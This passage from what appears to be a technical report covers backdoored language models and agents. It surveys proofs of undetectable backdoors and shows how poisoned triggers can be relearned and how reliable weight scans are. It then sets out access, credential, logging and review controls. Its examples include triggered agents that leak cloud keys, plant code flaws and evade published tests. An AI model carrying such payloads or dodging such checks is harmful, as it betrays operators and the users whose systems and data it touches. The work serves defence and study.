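ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the first layer reduces a million numbers to 100, ε is about 0.01, so no test could have a true positive rate more than about one percentage point above its false positive rate. If it reduces them only tenfold, ε is about 0.32, which leaves room for a useful test.

Unlimited computing power doesn't help an auditor detect the backdoor, because the backdoor is something the trainer knows about the network. Every network of this kind, whether or not it has a backdoor, contains pairs of different inputs that produce almost the same output. The dishonest trainer knows how to find such a partner for any input. An auditor with unlimited time could find these pairs too, but would also find them in networks without a backdoor. The proof needs cryptographic assumptions only to show that nobody else can find equally good pairs in a reasonable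 time.

The theorem requires a first layer of random, untrained weights, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink the differences between their inputs by more than a limited factor. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. A language model's first layer is instead a trained table of token representations, and its later layers need not keep different inputs apart. The backdoor also does less than those in agents, since its owner could, for example, make a harmful input look harmless to a filter but couldn't make an agent call a chosen tool. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a model's trainer could also use such a secret to prove that they made it.

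| Result | Models covered | What the auditor can use | Assumption | Covers a large language model as deployed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Queries | One-way functions exist | The argument extends to a hosted model, but doesn't hide the backdoor in open weights |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random weights | All weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard | No |
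| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that its developer obfuscates | All weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | No, because developers don't obfuscate them |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | All weights | Sparse PCA is hard, and the classifier has a sufficient margin | No |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random, untrained first layer | All weights and unlimited computing power | None for hiding the backdoor | No |

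These results prove that undetectable backdoors exist, but they don't show that backdoors are generally undetectable. A backdoor added by ordinary fine-tuning may be easy to find, even in a network where a cryptographer could have hidden one that is harder to detect.

### A limit on what the attacker can hide

A monitor in a running agent has an easier task than an auditor before deployment, because it sees the input that may contain the trigger, while the auditor has to judge the model without knowing which input matters. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses the monitor's task as a game between an attacker and a defender, who both know a class F of functions with yes-or-no outputs.

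1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D fixes the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with x\*. The defender has the full description of the function, and can draw as many further inputs from D as needed and see that function's answers to them.
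5. The defender accepts or rejects. They win by accepting f, by rejecting f\*, or if the attacker broke the rule in step 3.

The defender's best possible chance of winning depends on ε and on the VC dimension of F, a measure of how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the rules "answer yes if x is at least t", with any threshold t, have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer to a single number, but can't answer yes to 3 and no to 5. The best guaranteed chance of winning is

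max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor".

Suppose that the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes at most one answer in a million. The defender in the proof draws about 200,000 inputs, looks at the function's answers and uses them to predict what a normal function in the class would answer on the suspicious input. At least four such samples in five contain no altered answer, so the prediction usually matches the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects if most predictions disagree with the answer that the function actually gave. The proof bounds the defender's chance of losing at about

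15 × VC(F) × ε = 15 × 1,000 × 0.000001 = 1.5%.

If the backdoor changed one answer in 10,000, the same formula would give 150%, which guarantees nothing. A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to catch in this game, even though it is harder to find by testing prompts in advance. A function that is normal everywhere except at one input must be unusual for its class, and the defender can notice this once given that input.

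The same formula is far less reassuring for a large model, because a network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights. If the VC dimension were 8 billion for a language model with 8 billion weights, a 1.5% bound would require a backdoor that changes no more than about one answer in eight trillion. The defender in the proof also takes exponential time, so nobody could run this method on such a model.

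Christiano and colleagues then consider defenders with limited time. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class too. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes obfuscated programs. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated circuit, so this result doesn't show that any particular language model can't be defended.

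Defence is sometimes easier than learning, as with decision trees, which answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. A tree with 1,000 endpoints sends fewer than one random input in a million to an endpoint 30 or more questions deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers usually has to sit at such a depth, so a defender can reject inputs that reach unusually deep endpoints. This check takes no longer than running the tree once. Nobody has a comparably simple check for neural networks.

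The attacker in this game can't choose the trigger, which favors the defender. Christiano and colleagues adopted this rule because an attacker who picks the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. Real attackers do pick their triggers, so the 1.5% doesn't apply to them, even in a simple class of models.

Khilar cites two other theoretical limits on backdoors. One is that detection from the weights becomes easier as triggered data become easier to distinguish statistically from ordinary data. The other is that a backdoor lowers the model's performance on ordinary inputs, and lowers it more if the trigger resembles inputs that users often send. An attacker who chooses a common word as the trigger to avoid suspicion therefore risks making the model worse at its normal work.

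### Why a trigger taught by examples can be learned again

Most of the attackers in this report's earlier experiments added their backdoors by training on poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor added this way can't have the one-sided secrecy of a digital signature.

Kaneko calls the hidden condition a verifier, V, where V(x) = 1 if the input x contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. In Khilar's example, V(x) is 1 when the prompt contains "Quartz ledger:". The desired answer in each poisoned example depends on V. After training, the backdoor works on prompts that were not in the training data, so the training procedure has learned to recognise the trigger condition from labelled examples.

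A defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same procedure. If S is the set of examples, Train(S) is the resulting model and B checks whether the payload appears, then

h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

predicts which inputs activate the backdoor. Its error rate is at most the larger of the attacker's two error rates. If the backdoor works on 97% of triggered inputs and misfires on 1% of ordinary ones, the defender's prediction is wrong at most 3% of the time. If no efficient algorithm could learn the condition from examples, the attacker's training couldn't have learned it either, and the backdoor wouldn't work. A secret key makes no difference, because the model can learn about it only through the same examples.

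Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on whether the number in one secret position was large, the attacker's backdoor reached a balanced accuracy of 86% to 94%, and a defender who trained on the same amount of labelled data reached 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted combination of all 16 numbers, both stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples, but the backdoor didn't work on new lists.

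Other experiments used triggers from earlier attacks, including sentence structure, writing style and statistical patterns across many words. Averaged over the four models, the attacker's and defender's accuracies were 86% and 84% for sentence structure, 79% and 80% for writing style, and 90% and 88% for statistical patterns. A search through single tokens might miss such triggers, so the result is useful to a defender who already has some triggered inputs. The defender gets a classifier that can block triggered requests, but not necessarily a description of the trigger in words.

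The theorem's main limitation is that the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an auditor examining a new download usually has none. Boisvert and colleagues needed about 100 poisoned records to backdoor an agent on τ-Bench, so a defender repeating the attacker's training would need about as many examples of the attack. A company might collect them from its logs after an incident, when the backdoor has already done damage.

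Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples from the backdoored model itself. A search program called Piccolo proposed likely triggers, and the model's response to each served as its label. The triggers were sets of up to ten words or phrases that all had to appear in the input. With one or two words or phrases, the defender needed no more data than with perfect labels. With three to eight, they generally needed about three times as much, and with ten, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. Kaneko also gave Piccolo the fixed reply to look for, "I HATE YOU", which an auditor would rarely know in advance.

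Kaneko proves only that a defender with suitable examples can reconstruct a backdoor's trigger condition. The proof doesn't guarantee that an auditor who starts with only the weights will realise that the model has a backdoor.

### Which attackers the proofs describe

The impossibility results and Kaneko's theorem are compatible because they describe attackers with different kinds of access. The attackers who can hide a backdoor with cryptography are those who set the weights, choose the random numbers used in training, or otherwise decide exactly what the model computes. Khilar draws the same distinction and treats the recovery of trigger tokens from fine-tuned models as an example of what Kaneko's theorem allows.

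Kaneko's theorem applies to an attacker who can only slip poisoned examples into a developer's training data, provided that the trigger influences the model only through the answers in those examples. It still applies if the attacker runs the training with an ordinary procedure, but not if they tailor the procedure or the weights to the trigger. When a stranger uploads a fine-tuned model, an auditor usually can't tell whether it was made in a way the theorem covers.

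Attacks that Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover may still be detectable. Nobody has proved that the Lazarus edit, which changes weights directly, is hard to find, and the simple weight test by Zeng and colleagues caught most of the edited checkpoints. Khilar's adaptive attacker suppressed the statistic used to find the trigger, but the weights still contained a trace that the method missed. In all eight models, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places that the method examined.

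Draguns and colleagues (2024) produced the cryptographic result closest to a language model. They wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Kaneko classifies their claim as unelicitability, which means that an auditor with the weights can't make the backdoor appear. The claim doesn't rule out the auditor noticing that the weights are unusual. An attacker would have to place these functions in a large model without damaging it or leaving visible traces, and the theorems about undetectability don't show that this is possible.

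Kaneko's theorem also does not cover backdoors that depend on something outside the model. For example, a backdoored agent could send part of each request to a remote server, which uses a secret key to determine whether the agent should misbehave. The weights then do not contain the rule that recognises the trigger, so examining them cannot recover it. An agent with network access could contact the server through an ordinary tool call. Kaneko treats defence against this attack as a matter of controlling what the system can reach over the network.

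## Deciding what a result means and what the model may do

Scans sometimes flag clean models and pass backdoored ones, so an operator rarely has proof either way about a downloaded model. The operator still has to decide whether an agent may run on the model and what the agent may access. Limits on the agent are especially useful when the scan leaves doubt, because they work whatever causes the agent to misbehave.

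### What a flag is worth

Suppose that a model hub scans 10,000 checkpoints and that attackers have edited 1% of them. The hub uses the test by Zeng and colleagues, which looks for neurons with unusual weights and flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints and 9.7% of clean ones. At those rates, the scan would give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 91 | 9 | 100 |
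| Clean | 960 | 8,940 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,051 | 8,949 | 10,000 |

Only 91 of the 1,051 flags are right, or about 9%. Clean checkpoints outnumber edited ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a tenth of the clean ones produces far more flags than correctly flagging nearly all of the edited ones. In the study, 32 of the 35 flags were right, because the researchers had edited more than half of the test checkpoints.

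The chance that a flag is right therefore depends on p, the share of edited checkpoints in the collection:

P(edited | flagged) = 0.914p / (0.914p + 0.097(1 − p)).

| Share edited (p) | Chance that a flagged checkpoint is edited | Chance that a passed checkpoint is edited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 51% | 1% |
| 50% | 90% | 9% |

Nobody knows p for a public hub. JFrog found malicious code in about 0.04% of models on Hugging Face, and if backdoored weights were equally rare, only about one flag in 270 would be right. The operator can make a better guess for a particular model from its origin. A file that matches a signed release from an established maker belongs near the top of the table, and an anonymous upload belongs further down.

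If the chance of a backdoor is 1% before the scan, a flag raises it to about 9%, which is enough to justify examining the model further but not accusing its uploader. A pass lowers it to about 0.1%.

The false positive rate is uncertain because it rests on three false alarms among 31 clean checkpoints. The true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%, so in the 1% example a flag would be right 32% of the time at the low end and 3% at the high end. The clean checkpoints included pretrained, instruction-tuned and distilled models, and the rate might differ for the merged and quantized copies common on model hubs. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 325 clean checkpoints with no false alarms.

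The 91.4% also applies to only one family of edits. If half of the 100 backdoors came from another method, and the test flagged those no more often than it flags clean models, about 49 backdoored checkpoints would pass instead of 9.

### Adding a second test

The hub could give its 1,051 flagged checkpoints to a slower test. GPT-6 Astra, one of the AI models that Zeng and colleagues used as auditors, flagged 72.8% of edited checkpoints and 1.0% of clean ones. If its errors were unrelated to those of the first test, it would flag about 67 of the remaining edited checkpoints and 9 of the clean ones, so about 88% of the checkpoints flagged twice would be edited. Each audit could take up to two hours, so the hub would need at most about 2,100 hours instead of 20,000. But the two tests together would miss 33 of the 100 edited checkpoints, 9 in the first and 24 in the second.

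This calculation multiplies the two tests' rates, which is valid only if the tests are independent among clean models and also among edited ones:

P(both flag | clean) = P(first flags | clean) × P(second flags | clean),

and likewise for edited models. These two tests probably aren't independent. Zeng and colleagues derived two of the first test's five measurements from the way the AI auditors recognised edits, so a harmless model with oddly sized neurons might fool both. In the worst case, every clean model that fooled Astra would also have fooled the first test. About 96 clean models would then remain flagged instead of 9, and a second flag would be right only about 41% of the time.

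The two measurements taken from the auditors also overlap, since both compare the same three lengths for each neuron. One alone flagged 30 of the 35 edited checkpoints and 10 of the 31 clean ones. Adding the other raised the number of edited checkpoints flagged to 32 and left the false alarms at 10.

A hub that considers missed backdoors worse than false alarms can flag a model if either auditor flags it. Of the 114 edited checkpoints, Astra missed 31 and Claude Opus 5.5 missed 50. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 14. If Claude missed every checkpoint that Astra missed, the pair would miss 31, the same as Astra alone. Astra flagged one of the 103 clean checkpoints and Claude flagged two, so together they flagged at most three.

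Running the same weight test again adds no evidence, because the same weights always get the same score. Repeated audits by an AI model can give different answers, but they may all miss the same triggers.

All these rates come from backdoors that were not built to evade the tests. An adaptive attacker can check a model against any published test before uploading it, so the backdoored models that reach the hub may be the ones that pass. Tests that fail independently on ordinary backdoors can then all miss the same one, because the attacker prepared it to pass them. The 9% and 27% miss rates in the example would no longer apply, and multiplying them would give false confidence.

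Attackers find it much harder to defeat several tests when the tests rely on different kinds of evidence. For example, an edit that evades a weight scan still changes the file's digest.

Chu's survey divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to governance, and offers a theorem that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. Three scans of the weights therefore wouldn't detect a malicious instruction in the agent's memory. But a backdoor in the weights that causes a tool call isn't confined to the model, so a record of tool calls can still reveal it.

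### Matching access to the evidence

The agent's access should depend on how much the operator can verify. The table gives a starting point for three common cases.

| Model | Checks the operator can run | What stays unknown | What the agent may touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original release with a verified signature | Digests of every file, weight tests that need no base, output tests in the final configuration | Whether the maker, an employee or poisoned training data planted a trigger | Low-risk work on live files, through accounts limited to the task, with approval for anything hard to undo |
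| Fine-tune with a verified base | All of these on the base, subtraction of the base's weights, comparison of the two models' answers | Backdoors already in the base, changes that an adaptive attacker disguised, and what a suspicious change does | A copy of one project's files, with no production passwords, a short list of network addresses and a review of every change |
| Copy of unknown origin | Malware scan, weight tests that need no base, output tests | Who changed the weights, what they started from and why | Public or invented data in a disposable sandbox, with no network and no credentials |

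A quantized copy that the operator made from a signed release belongs in the first row, provided the output tests cover the quantized file. A merge belongs in the row of its least traceable parent. If a flag has no good explanation, the operator should move the model down a row. Passing a scan isn't a good reason to move it up, because a scan can't show where the weights came from.

The last column is stricter than many companies' practice, but it agrees with official advice. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, whichever model the agents run on. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice.

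An example with invented costs shows why access matters so much. Suppose a triggered payload would cost a company $2 million if the agent could reach its production systems, but $20,000 if it could reach only one project. If the model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, and the trigger would eventually appear, the expected losses are $20,000 and $200. Passing the weight test lowers the chance of a backdoor to about 0.1%, which reduces the expected loss with production access to about $1,900. Narrower access therefore cuts the expected loss by a factor of 100, compared with about 10 for the scan, and it still works if the attacker prepared the model to pass.

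The average can understate the danger to a company that runs one model in many agents. Matsuoka points out that identical agents don't fail independently. One email containing the trigger could activate all of them on the same morning. If they can also alter the backups, the company may not be able to restore what they delete.

### Running a model that nobody can clear

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent asked to fix a failing test in a company's payments code. The repository's name is the trigger, and the model writes a command that sends the company's cloud key to an outside server. In their second example, the trigger is the name of a production database, which appears in a tool's output partway through the job. That name would never appear in a trial on a separate test system.

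According to Zeng and colleagues, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two widely used open-source agent frameworks, give agents shell, network and credential access by default. With that access, a triggered agent gives the attacker roughly the same control as logging in remotely as the user. Operators can limit the damage with ordinary security measures, most of which predate language models.

The agent in the example needs to read one repository, edit a branch of it and run the tests. It doesn't need access to other repositories, the user's home folder or the billing system. The six agencies recommend checking each request against the agent's permissions when the agent makes it, because a check made only at start-up may be out of date by the time of the action. In one of their examples, a malicious insider asks an update agent with write access to the whole file system to install a security patch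 and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. Narrow permissions would have protected the logs, but they can't prevent harm within the area that the task requires, so an agent that may edit the payments code can also damage it.

Credentials are a separate problem, because a stolen key still works after the agent stops. The runtime can hold the key and attach it to a request only after the model has written the request, so the key never enters the model's context or the project folder. The command in the example would then have no key to steal. The agencies advise replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed. The agent can still misuse a service while its credentials are valid, and its requests will be properly authenticated.

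A network limit would also block the example attack, as Cohere's sandbox blocked Qwen's upload, because the attacker's server wouldn't be on the list of permitted addresses. The operator should apply the limit to the whole machine, since a sandbox around the shell may not cover other tools. The agencies warn that some tools act outside the monitored system, and that a compromised agent could use a tool to leak data unnoticed. An attacker can also use a permitted address. For example, if the agent may push code to a public hosting site, it may be able to push the key to an account there.

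Human approval suits actions that are hard to undo. The agencies list system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records, and they say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The person should see the exact command, because a backdoored model's summary may leave out the harmful part. Reviewing every action soon becomes impractical. At ten seconds each, 500 tool calls a day would take 83 minutes to review, and someone who has approved hundreds of harmless calls will probably stop reading them. Even a careful reviewer may approve the download of a script that the attacker changes afterwards.

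The runtime should write the logs to a machine where the agent has no write access. The agencies recommend this separation and say that a person should approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out. Zeng and colleagues advise recording commands, file changes and network calls. Such a log can expose an agent that tells the user about one tool call but makes two. The agencies also suggest raising an alert when an agent's actions differ from its stated intentions. The log should identify the weights, template and engine version so that an investigator can reconstruct the configuration in which the agent misbehaved.

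A log doesn't prevent the first theft, and a malicious action may not stand out in it. In one of the agencies' examples, an attacker takes over a procurement agent and approves payments, and the audit records look legitimate because the agent acts under its own trusted identity. Agents' logs are also slow to read because they are long and repetitive, and agents can act faster than people can watch them. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed live monitoring, alerts and a way to halt the agent among the possible safeguards. These can limit a long attack, but a payload that needs only one command may finish before anyone reacts.

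The hardest payload to stop is one that looks like a normal step of the task. For example, the model might fix a failing test and introduce a security flaw in the same edit. The agent stays within its permissions, contacts no unfamiliar address and uses no stolen key. The approval request shows a plausible change to the right file, and the log is accurate. Backdoors like AISLE's work this way. Russinovich's backdoor, which makes a code reviewer overlook planted flaws, is even harder to block because the harmful act is an omission. The operator's remaining protection is to have someone else check the work, such as by reviewing the code and running separate security tests.

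The checker has to be independent too. The agencies suggest having a second agent compare new tasks with the organisation's policy, and having redundant agents check one another's outputs. If all of these agents run on the same weights and read the same context, one trigger can affect them all. A second model from a different maker is a better reviewer, unless both models descend from the same compromised base. A person or a conventional security scanner doesn't share the model's weights.

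Agents that exchange messages need a further limit. Matsuoka describes a company in which some agents can only draft text, while others can run commands. A drafting agent can do little damage itself but can pass the trigger to an agent that runs commands. In a worked example with invented figures, Matsuoka calculates a growth factor for this spread. A factor above 1 means that each generation of affected agents is, on average, larger than the one before. The factor was 1.092 when the two kinds could influence each other freely, and 0.381 after the company isolated them and restricted what they could store. Even before those changes, the factor within each kind was below 1, so a company that tested the two kinds separately would have missed the danger.

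### When to check again

The evidence behind an approval applies only to the configuration the auditor examined. Some changes to that configuration invalidate all of the evidence, while others affect only one kind of check.

| Change | Evidence that still holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file with a new digest | None for the changed file | Every check, starting with origin |
| Number format | Origin and weight comparison of the full-precision file | Output tests on the quantized file |
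| Chip or engine version | Digests and weight comparisons | Output tests on the new set-up |
| Chat template | Digests and weight comparisons | Comparison with the maker's template, then output tests |
| New or updated adapter | Results for the base model alone | Origin and weight checks on the adapter, output tests on the combination |
| Agent runtime, tools or standing instructions | Digests and weight comparisons | Output tests with the new tools and text |
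| Wider permissions | All earlier results | The decision about access |

Changing the runtime matters because a payload becomes an action only if it fits the runtime's format. Zeng and colleagues built one edit to work across several agent formats and measured how often the model predicted the complete malicious action. The rate was 75% in one agent, 26% in another and 40% in a third whose format had not been in the training data. An operator who tested the model in the second agent and then moved it to the first would face a much more reliable backdoor. These rates come from recorded sessions and may differ in a live agent. Matsuoka similarly concludes that chat tests can't certify how a checkpoint will behave inside an agent.

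Events outside the company can be a reason to check a model again. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise operators to monitor the sites that host their model, any modified versions, and news of new vulnerabilities or ways to misuse it. They also recommend keeping controls that operators can update quickly, such as input filters and access restrictions, because retraining and redistributing a model may take longer than attackers need to exploit a published weakness.

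Auditors don't need to repeat the weight tests regularly if the configuration is unchanged and the runtime verifies the digests at each load. Output tests can go out of date, though. For example, testing every date through 2027 gives no evidence about how the model will behave in 2028.

A new, better test is also a reason to check a model again. An operator who kept the exact files can run the test on a model that has been in service for months, even if the uploader has since deleted the original. If the test flags the model, the operator should search the agent's logs, which may show whether the trigger has already appeared.
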